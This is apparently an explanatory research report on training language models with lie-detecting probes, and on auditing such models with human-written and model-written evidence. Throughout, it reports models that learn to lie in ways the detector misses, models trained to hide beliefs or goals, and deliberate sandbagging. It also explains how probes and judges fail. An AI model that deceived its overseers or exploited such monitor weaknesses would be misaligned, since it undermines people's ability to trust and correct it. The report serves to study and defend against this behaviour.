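This gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth and a detected lie a 12% chance. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the detected lie, but their own formula gives 12%, and Hollinsworth and colleagues also give 12% for the same rewards. The 5% would fit a three-point gap in reward, which is the gap between a detected and an undetected lie.

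Whether lying pays depends on the detector's true positive rate, t. The following is arithmetic from the rewards, not an experimental result. If a system lies without knowing which lies the detector will flag, its average reward for a lie is

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

A lie scores more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. The threshold is similar in the labels, where lies score higher than truthful answers on average only if t is below about 38%. A detector that caught half of all lies would therefore seem good enough to make honesty the better policy.

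In the experiments, however, deception took over when the true positive rate fell below about 70% to 75%. At 70%, a lie chosen blindly earns −0.1 on average, far less than the truth. But a system that tries many answers during training doesn't have to choose blindly, because it can repeat the lies that earned a high reward. If a share q of its lies get past the detector, each lie earns an average of

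2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1,

which is more than 1 once q is above two thirds. With a true positive rate of 70%, 30% of lies pass at the start, so the system has to learn which ones pass well enough to roughly double that share.

In the main experiments, the system wrote eight answers to each question during training. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of eight lies would pass, assuming that each has the same independent chance:

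| True positive rate | Average reward for a blind lie | Lies marked "chosen" over the truth | Chance that at least one of eight lies passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.10 | 55% | More than 99% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 43% | More than 99% |
| 70% | −0.10 | 30% | 94% |
| 90% | −0.70 | 18% | 57% |
| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 8% |

Lies about the same question are likely to resemble one another, so the real chances are probably lower. We also can't use the table to predict the point at which deception takes over, because that depends on how well the system can learn from the lies that pass.

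### Learning with and without new answers

Cundy and Gleave trained systems on the same labels in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the answers already in the dataset. For each pair, it makes the chosen answer c more likely and the rejected answer r less likely, by minimising

−log σ(k × [log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r))]).

Here π is the probability the system gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, which is the original Llama model after a round of ordinary training on the chosen answers. The constant k controls how far the system can move from the reference model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

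In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the system writes a group of new answers to each question. A reward model, which Cundy and Gleave trained on the labelled pairs, scores the answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

For example, suppose the thesis writer asks whether the navigator knew about the fuel. The system writes five truthful answers, two lies that the detector would flag and one that it would miss. If the reward model predicts the rewards perfectly, the average is 0.625. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.99:

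| Answer | Reward | Score within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 | +1.39 |
| Truthful answer | 1 | +0.38 |
| Detected lie | −1 | −1.64 |

The undetected lie is reinforced most strongly, even though most lies in the group scored badly. DPO would use only the one lie in the dataset for that question, so the system would have much less chance to learn what separates undetected lies from detected ones.

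The two methods produced very different systems. With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive once the detector's true positive rate was below about 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the systems more closely, using 100 questions for each:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
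|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions. Training it with a good detector lowered that rate, while training it with a poor one made the rate much higher.

The researchers compared the DPO system with one that lies exactly as often as the labels favour lying. With the corrected figure of 12%, that system would lie 23% of the time at a true positive rate of 82%, while the DPO system lied 15% of the time. This fits their view that DPO could learn how often labellers preferred lies, but could hardly learn to tailor its lies to the detector.

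The point at which GRPO becomes dangerous is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave put it at about 70% in one place and 75% in another, and they report in an appendix that systems became honest above about 60%. In the same appendix, they trained a stronger reward model on the actual rewards, not just on which answer labellers chose, and systems then became honest only above about 75%. A better reward model learns more about which lies the detector misses, so keeping the system honest takes a better detector.

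The number of undetected lies in the data may explain much of the pattern. The labelled set had 58,500 deceptive answers. A detector with a true positive rate of 70% misses about 17,550 of them, but one with a rate of 99% misses only 585, which leaves a reward model few examples to learn from. The stronger reward model correctly identified about 55% of undetected lies at a true positive rate of 70% and about 35% at 88%, while the share of deceptive answers fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest difference in the reward model could by itself cause such a large difference in behaviour.

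In these experiments, loosening the probe's threshold to allow a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1% raised the true positive rate from about 68% to 91%. A developer who set a strict threshold to reduce the trusted labellers' work could therefore end up with a deceptive system, when a looser threshold on the same probe would have produced a mostly honest one.

### Keeping the system close to its starting point

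GRPO training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given question is

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

taken over the answers y that the trained system gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the system comes to prefer answers that the reference model would rarely give. Training then maximises

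reward − k × KL.

Suppose the reference model tells the truth 80% of the time and tells an undetected lie 20% of the time. Swapping these two rates would raise the average reward from 1.2 to 1.8. The KL divergence between the two versions is

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.83.

With k = 0.1, the swap loses 0.08 and gains 0.6, so it produces a net gain. With k = 1, the loss rises to 0.83, which is more than the swap gains.

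Cundy and Gleave varied the strength of the penalty, k, at two settings of the detector. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, a weak penalty (k below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and deception fell as the penalty was strengthened. When the true positive rate was about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less, probably because the reward model had too few undetected lies to learn from. DPO systems were deceptive in fewer than 10% of answers at every strength tried, but Cundy and Gleave report this only for the setting with the higher true positive rate.

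Developers usually think of the KL penalty as a way to keep a model's writing fluent, and answers did become repetitive under the weakest penalties. Here the penalty also kept some systems honest, but only because the reference model was already mostly honest. If earlier training had made the reference model deceptive, the same penalty would have helped preserve the deception.

### Scores that still gave the deceptive systems away

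After training, Cundy and Gleave ran each system's answers through the original Llama model and applied the detector to that model's activations. Training could therefore change those activations only by changing the words of the answers. The main results show whether systems learned to give answers that the detector misses, but they provide little evidence about whether training changed how the systems represent a lie.

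Answers from the system trained with the 57% detector nearly always scored below the threshold used in training, even though 93% of them were lies. But many of these lies scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms. The scores of the honest GRPO system, trained with the 95% detector, looked very similar to those of truthful answers.

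An evaluator could therefore look at the whole distribution of scores, not just the number of flagged answers. If a system's answers pass the detector but score higher than known honest answers, something may be wrong. This is only a warning, because the DPO system's scores were also raised even though 85% of its answers were truthful. A lower threshold would also have flagged many of those truthful answers.

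### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave used GRPO only on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found no clear effect of size. They saw reasons to expect an effect in either direction. Probes separate true and false answers slightly better in larger models, with an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters and 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger reward models learn from fewer examples, so they might learn to recognise the lies that a good detector misses, even if there are only a few.

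Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used the same dataset and rewards, and a close variant of GRPO. They adjusted the penalty continually during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15 for every model, because a fixed penalty lets some models change more than others.

The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that are deceptive and score below 0.999. With a true positive rate of 99% in training, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The largest model had only one training run, but with that model excluded, the downward trend for Llama was still statistically significant at true positive rates of 80% or more. Results for Qwen were noisier, with a significant decline at 90% and 99% but none at 70% or below.

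The detector catches 99% of lies in the dataset, yet 14% of answers contained undetected lies, partly because the system's lies may differ from the dataset's. Another reason is the threshold of 0.999, which caught only about 80% of the dataset's lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. The stricter setting used in training might have flagged some of the 14%.

The decline with size is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training removed more lies from larger models. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that small models tend to invent details that are not in the context. Some of the small models' answers classed as deceptive may therefore be errors, which larger models would make less often with or without a detector.

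The researchers compared two possible influences on the final rate of undetected deception: how deceptive the reference model already was, and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest answers. Both were associated with more deception in the final system, usually to a similar degree. With weaker detectors, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more than small ones did, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models made up for this. The comparison is observational, so an unmeasured factor could explain these associations.

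To find out whether the detector missed lies because it was reading the original model's activations, they also trained a new probe on the trained system's activations. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the rate of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between training runs. Refitting the same kind of probe on the same kind of data was therefore not enough to catch the lies the detector had missed.

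### How the judge changed the results

The newer study also suggests that the 2025 one missed some deception. Cundy and Gleave had asked GPT-4o to call each answer either truthful or deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it instructions that covered misleading omissions and allowed a third verdict, "ambiguous". They then applied both sets of instructions to 200 answers from each of three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

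| Model | Deceptive under the old instructions | Deceptive under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Trained with a true positive rate of 70% | 57.5% | 74.0% |

The two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on 33 of the trained system's answers. A person who knew neither verdict judged 28 of those answers deceptive. The old instructions therefore missed more deception after training than before, which would make the training look safer than it was.

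Even under the old instructions, this system was deceptive in 57.5% of its answers, whereas Cundy and Gleave found that similar systems were overwhelmingly deceptive at about the same true positive rate. Deception generally rose less sharply in the newer experiments as the detector got worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is mainly because the KL divergence was controlled differently and the reward model was trained for less time. Developers should not assume that a boundary of 70% or 75% will apply to their own systems.

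### False alarms when the detector comes from other data

All the results so far come from detectors trained on the same kind of conversation as the system. Developers often won't have labelled lies for a new task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on MASK and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements. They applied these detectors to DolusChat. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the following false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90%:

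| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not tested |

The systems trained with these detectors had about as little undetected deception as those trained with the DolusChat detector. A trusted labeller corrects each false alarm, so false alarms add labelling work without making the labels worse. However, the comparison matched detectors by their true positive rate on DolusChat, and measuring that rate requires labelled lies from DolusChat. A developer without them would not know whether a borrowed detector was catching 90% of lies or 60%.

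The same problem can arise within one dataset. The answers in DolusChat came from more capable models and were short and clear. Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced them with answers written by the Llama models but kept the old detector. At high true positive rates, it then flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's honest answers. Adding the model's own answers to the detector's training data largely solved this.

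False alarms matter because the procedure is meant to save expensive labels. Cundy and Gleave calculate the number needed as

(lies needed to train the detector) / f + N × [t × f + FPR × (1 − f)],

where N is the number of answers, f is the share that are lies and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and the detector needs 300 lies for training and has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. For 120,000 answers, the developer needs 3,000 + 15,000 = 18,000 expensive labels.

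If the developer instead checked 18,000 answers at random, the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, so the system would still have an incentive to lie. (The paper gives 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) With the detector, a blind lie earns −0.4 on average. But if the detector flagged 67% of honest answers and 90% of lies, as in the worst result for Qwen, the developer would need about 86,000 expensive labels, and checking every answer might be simpler.

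### Rejecting every flagged answer

Both studies also tested a cheaper version called SOLiD-Defer, in which no trusted labeller checks flagged answers. Every flagged answer gets a reward of −1, even if it is honest. Cundy and Gleave calculate that this saves 48,600 expensive labels from the trusted labeller for a set of 60,000 lies and 60,000 honest answers, at a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

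The two versions differ only in how they treat honest answers that the detector wrongly flags. In SOLiD-Defer, such an answer beats a flagged lie half the time and an undetected lie only 5% of the time. If there are many false alarms, a system could therefore learn to avoid honest answers that resemble lies, and learn more about what the detector flags.

Cundy and Gleave found signs of this. SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the full procedure at most true positive rates, but deception rose again at rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. The rise came mostly from one training run at 95%. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not reproduce the rise, even with a detector trained on MASK that flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest this is because clearly honest answers still earned more reward on average than doubtful ones, but they did not test this. They recommend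 SOLiD-Defer where the labelling budget is tight and false alarms are rare, which seems sensible given the mixed evidence.

### Lies that nobody asked for

The detectors in both studies learned mainly from lies that someone had asked a model to write. When Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers from the Llama models themselves, they usually instructed the models to deceive, but the models also gave some deceptive answers without that instruction. The DolusChat detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful answers to the same questions with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00. For the uninstructed lies, the AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72.

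| Model | Uninstructed lies in the test set | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 271 | 9% |
| Llama 70B | 122 | 2% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken. The uninstructed lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answers did. Some may not be lies, because a language model assigned the labels. Even so, a true positive rate of 99% on written lies is weak evidence of how many of a system's own lies a detector will catch. If the thesis writer's system told him "no" without any instruction to lie, its answer might be much closer to those that these detectors missed.

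The incentive calculation also depends on the detection rate for the lies the system would actually tell in training. A developer who measured a 95% detection rate on DolusChat would expect an average reward of −0.85 for a blind lie. If the system's own lies were like the uninstructed ones from Llama 8B, of which 9% were caught, the average would be 1.73, and the system would have an incentive to lie even without searching for lies that pass.

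### Other limits of the experiments

Simulated labellers made the experiments easy to control but unlike ordinary labelling. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the cheap labeller preferred undetected lies at a fixed rate. Real labellers also compare two honest answers and choose the more helpful one. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that DolusChat has no measure of quality, so the experiments cannot show whether a system that became more honest also became less useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure wider effects on the models' abilities either.

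The background facts in DolusChat also make it possible to identify every lie from the text alone. A model that reads the whole conversation could do this without a probe, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to be more accurate than a probe. Probes should be more useful where the text does not reveal the truth, but neither study tested that. For questions that nobody can check, it is unrealistic to assume that a trusted labeller always recognises a flagged lie. SOLiD-Defer has the same problem, because someone still has to label the lies used to train its detector.

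Neither study included models that reason at length before answering. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that long reasoning might make deception harder to detect, although developers could also monitor the reasoning. They add that some developers may let models move further from their starting point than a KL divergence of 0.15. Cundy and Gleave had already noted a trend towards weaker KL penalties in training for reasoning, which could remove one of the protections that worked in their experiments.

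### Advice to developers

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on data like the system's own, a training method such as DPO that does not explore, and a strong KL penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest model. But catching more lies brings more false alarms, methods that explore generally produce more capable systems than DPO, and a strong penalty also limits useful changes. It is also uncertain how much combining the three helps, because the strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector was good.

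Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasize the detector's training data most. They advise developers to collect varied, representative examples before trying larger models, and to train the detector on the system's own answers if the system will learn from its own answers. This is probably the most useful advice in either study, since the true positive rate means little if the examples are unlike the system's lies. The advice is hard to follow when a system seldom lies. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, finding even 300 lies would take about 300,000 expensive labels.

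Cundy calls the method potentially very powerful but risky, and says developers need good validation to know whether it is working. He and Gleave therefore recommend monitoring the trained system with something that was not used for labelling. A developer who uses every available detector and every labelled lie to build the training data will have nothing independent left to test the trained system with.

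## Testing the trained system with new evidence and new probes

An evaluator has to plan the final test before training begins, to keep its questions, judges and evidence writers out of training.

### Running the final test

For the system that answers questions about stories, the test could go like this:

1. Before training, set aside a group of whole stories, one kind of pressure (such as the thesis writer's), and some judges and authors who will take no part in the training. Save the old probe's weights and threshold.
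2. After training, ask the system the questions in a neutral conversation and again under pressure.
3. Have people who have read each story in full mark the answers true or false. Use the neutral answers as evidence of what the system represents as true. The people marking the answers should not see probe scores or judges' verdicts.
4. Collect evidence for and against each answer from the new authors, using the matched design, and show it to the new judges.
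5. Run the old probe on all the answers. Fit a new probe to the system's labelled answers about half of the stories, and compare the two probes on the other half.
6. Look at the results only when every verdict and score is in. If developers then change the system in response, the next test needs fresh material.

The questions should include controls, where the same reply is honest, as in the labelled set for the probe. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a belief about the user's gender, and wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 controls about matters such as age or hair colour, on which the models had nothing to hide. For the story, an evaluator could pair the question about the fuel with one about something the navigator did not know.

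### The old probe and the new one

The evaluator can run the old probe either on the original model's activations as it reads the trained system's answers or on the trained system's own activations. If the probe misses lies in the original model's activations, the system has probably learned to word its lies differently. If it catches them there but misses them in the trained system's activations, the training has probably changed how the system represents them. A new probe that succeeds where the old one fails shows that the system still represents in a simple form whether an answer is false. If both probes fail, the evaluator cannot tell whether the system represents the answer as false in some other way or now represents it as true.

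A new probe needs examples of the trained system's own lies. Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes to each of their 13 trained models, but they used lies told on instruction about unrelated subjects, and the probes still did badly. Training the models seems to have caused part of the problem. When a prompt told the original models to hide the user's gender, the best of these probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.65 across all the models trained to conceal something.

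An honest system may not tell enough lies to fit a new probe. Cooney and colleagues had to drop one planned model because it did not lie consistently enough to provide training data. When this happens, the evaluator should report the shortage rather than fit a probe to lies told on request, because that probe would measure something different.

The honest examples should come from the trained system too. With the weakest penalty that Cundy and Gleave tried, their system began every answer with the words "Responding with caution" in brackets. A probe trained on that system's lies and another system's honest answers could score perfectly just by detecting those words.

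The new probe's threshold needs checking as well as its AUROC. One of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the models trained to conceal something. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, because a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests did not suit these models.

### Scoring human-written and model-written evidence separately

If developers trained the system against judges who read model-written evidence, the system may have learned which false answers such evidence fails to expose. New evidence from the same model is then only a partly independent test, and human-written evidence would be a better one. If people wrote the evidence used in training, model-written evidence would be the better test.

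The evaluator can compare the share of false answers that judges accept before and after training. These figures are invented:

| Evidence shown to the judge | False answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, as in training | 30% | 55% |
| Human-written | 30% | 34% |

Here the system has mostly learned to exploit weaknesses in the model-written evidence, and people can still expose its false answers. If both figures had risen to 45%, the answers would have become more convincing whether people or a model wrote the evidence, and that problem would be harder to fix. The average is about the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reported only the average would miss the difference.

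### When the checks agree and when they disagree

The evidence and the probe can disagree without either having failed, because the evidence helps test whether an answer is true, while the probe helps test whether it is honest.

| Result | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear the answer | It is true and honest | The system lies in a way that neither check detects | Run both checks on known lies of the same kind, and ask again in other contexts |
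| Only the probe flags it | The probe is reacting to pressure in the prompt | The judge has accepted a lie, or the answer is true but dishonest | Ask someone who knows the full story, and score honest answers to the same prompt |
| Only the evidence counts against it | The system has made an honest mistake, or the evidence is misleading | The system has learned to lie without raising its score | Check the source, then give the system a task that requires the disputed fact |
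| Both count against it | An honest mistake happens to coincide with a false alarm | The answer is a lie | Check the source, repeat the neutral question, and look for similar answers |

When an answer passes both checks, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the checks catch that kind of lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. With free users, the model behaved like the original. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged 2% of the false denials, which is no higher than its false positive rate, so clearing one of these denials provided no evidence that it was honest.

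The innocent explanation may be correct, because the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. But an evaluator who tested only with free users would have missed the goal. Adding an example of the suspected behaviour to the conversation may help, as it raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93 for a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics.

There is good evidence for the innocent explanation when only the probe flags an answer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one type of probe detected whether the prompt called for deception rather than whether the model actually deceived, so such a probe could flag a correct answer.

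The worrying explanation is more likely if the judge fails to flag the kinds of false statements the system makes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements, and assumed that a judge from the same group of models would not flag them. Their probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They left out answers that their own judge, a Claude model, rated as less clear-cut, so the probes would probably perform worse in ordinary use.

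Evidence can reveal a deceptive answer that the probe misses, as an example from the later SOLiD study shows. An activist asked how plans for a protest were going, and the system's private information included a leak of her personal data to the company she was protesting against. One trained system gave a vague reply about police and counter-protesters. Its detector score was 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 for another trained system's reply that disclosed the leak. Hollinsworth and colleagues classed the vague reply as deceptive, though it misleads mainly by omission. A probe trained to detect false statements may not catch that omission, but a judge shown the private information could.

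To separate a lie from an honest mistake, the evaluator can set a task that depends on the fact without asking about it. Cooney and colleagues asked their models to translate sentences into languages where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. In 60% of these tests for one base model and 78% for the other, the models used the gender they had been trained to believe. For the story, the evaluator could ask for a list of everyone who could have warned the crew. If the list includes the navigator, the system's denial to the thesis writer looks much more like a lie. Her absence would prove little, because even these models often failed to reveal a belief they had been trained to hold.

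A model's confession is weaker evidence of an error than it seems. Wang and colleagues had their password-locked model solve maths problems and then write the user's next message. These messages called the solution wrong for 77% of wrong solutions, but also for 40% of correct ones. If 5% of solutions were wrong, a message calling a solution wrong would raise the chance of an error to only about 9%.

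### How many flags are correct

Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are dishonest, and the probe has a true positive rate of 90%. It flags 45 of the dishonest answers and misses five. The number of false alarms depends on the 950 honest answers:

| False positive rate | Honest answers flagged | All answers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | 48 | 94% |
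| 14% | 133 | 178 | 25% |
| 67% | 637 | 682 | 7% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured these rates when comparing a detector trained on the system's own kind of data with detectors trained on other kinds of data. In the last case, a reviewer would have to check more than two thirds of the answers and would still miss five lies.

Training may change the probe's false positive rate, so the evaluator has to measure it again on the trained system's honest answers. Even if the probe flags none of 300 honest answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, in which case only 83% of flags would be correct. The evaluator needs about 1,000 honest answers without a flag to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%.

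The share of answers flagged in ordinary use does not reveal how many are dishonest. Most of the text-based classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested flagged about 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary requests, and some of the flagged replies did contain errors. With a true positive rate t and a false positive rate FPR, the estimated share of dishonest answers is

(share flagged − FPR) / (t − FPR).

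If t is 90% and 5% of answers are flagged, the estimate is 5.2% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, but 1.2% with a rate of 4%. An error of less than four percentage points in the false positive rate can change the estimate by more than a factor of four.

### What 300 honest answers prove

An evaluator who finds no dishonest answers in 300 independent trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. One dishonest answer among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would need 473 trials with no more than one dishonest answer to lower it to 1% again.

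These limits assume that the evaluator would recognise every dishonest answer. If the evaluator catches only a share t of them, a 1% limit becomes about 1% / t, which is 1.1% when t is 90%. In the later SOLiD study, the detector caught only 9% of the lies that the smaller Llama model tested told without being instructed to, which would raise the limit to 11%. People who have read the story should therefore label the answers in the final test, even though a probe costs far less.

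Trials are also less independent than they look when several questions concern the same story. With m questions per story and a correlation of ρ between them, n trials are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If the 300 questions come from 30 stories and ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 107, and the limit rises to 2.8%. Asking one question 300 times would measure the system's behaviour on that question alone.

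Even with perfect labels and independent trials, the limit holds only for questions of the kind tested, so finding no lies in answers about stories does not show that the system is honest about medical advice. Cooney and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and behave differently, for instance by making its lies easier to catch than in ordinary use. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this change in behaviour.

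### Two checks built from the same labels

If the probe and a judge each miss 10% of lies, 1% of lies get past both only if the two checks' misses are independent. If the lies that one check misses are harder than average for the other to catch, more than 1% get past both.

Shared labels make this unlikely. Suppose readers of the abridged edition labelled the answers used to fit the probe and train the judge model. They would have marked "no, she did not know" as true, along with similar answers about other characters. The probe and the judge could then agree on false answers because both had learned the readers' mistake.

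If each check misses a share m of lies, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

The same formula gives the share of honest answers that both flag, with the false positive rate in place of m. For the 1,000 answers above, with a false positive rate of 14% for each check:

| Correlation between errors | Lies that both miss | Honest answers that both flag | Correct flags where both agree |
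|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 19 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 76 | 36% |
| 1 | 5 | 133 | 25% |

At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing.

The evaluator should directly measure how often both checks miss the same lie. If each check misses 20 of 200 known lies and their misses are independent, both will miss about two of the same lies. If both actually miss 11, the estimated joint miss rate is 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. People who have read the full story must label the lies, because people who have read only the abridged version would mistake some lies for honest answers and count the checks as right to pass them.

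Even then, the estimate may be too low. Researchers can include a lie in a test only if they can show that the model believes otherwise, so at least one method must already have exposed it. Cooney and colleagues suggest that lies one method can expose may also be easier for other methods to detect. If so, the checks will perform better on any set of known lies than on the lies nobody has found.

### Published audits

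A limited search found no published study that shows judges written evidence, tests probes on the same answers, and also trains the system against either check. The closest studies each include part of this:

| Study | Text-based check | Probe | Training against a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | A model reads the conversation and the system's reasoning | New probes for each trained model | No |
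| Hollinsworth and colleagues, *Telling FIBS* | Models read an agent's actions | Several new designs | No |
| Cundy and Gleave | GPT-4o judges the answers | Old probe only | Yes, through the probe's effect on labels |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, *Scaling Trends* | GPT-4o judges the answers | Old probe and a refitted one | Yes, through the probe's effect on labels |

Cooney and colleagues came closest to a combined audit of answers. Their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, rated its confidence that the system had lied from 0 to 10, and they counted ratings of 8 or more as lies. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, well above that of any probe. But the researchers kept only lies where the system's written reasoning revealed its hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. This favoured the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how well a judge would do when it cannot read the system's reasoning.

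*Telling FIBS* provides contrary evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks and, in some runs, a hidden second task. They compared their best probe with a monitoring model that could not see the agent's reasoning. On the largest Qwen model, at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after beginning the hidden task. They set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test, which may overstate how well both methods work. On questions about hidden goals, the probe had no clear advantage over asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for asking the model.

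*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blinded test in which one team examined ten models for deliberate underperformance. According to the paper, the test exposed weaknesses in the methods but could not give reliable detection rates, because a team that has seen the answers cannot repeat it blind. The researchers tried probes only after the test had ended, when they already knew the answers.

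The two SOLiD studies would be the easiest to extend into a full audit, because their systems have already been trained against a probe and every lie contradicts facts in the prompt. An evaluator could have people and models write evidence from those facts, hide the facts from new judges, and compare the judges' verdicts with the outputs of the old and refitted probes.
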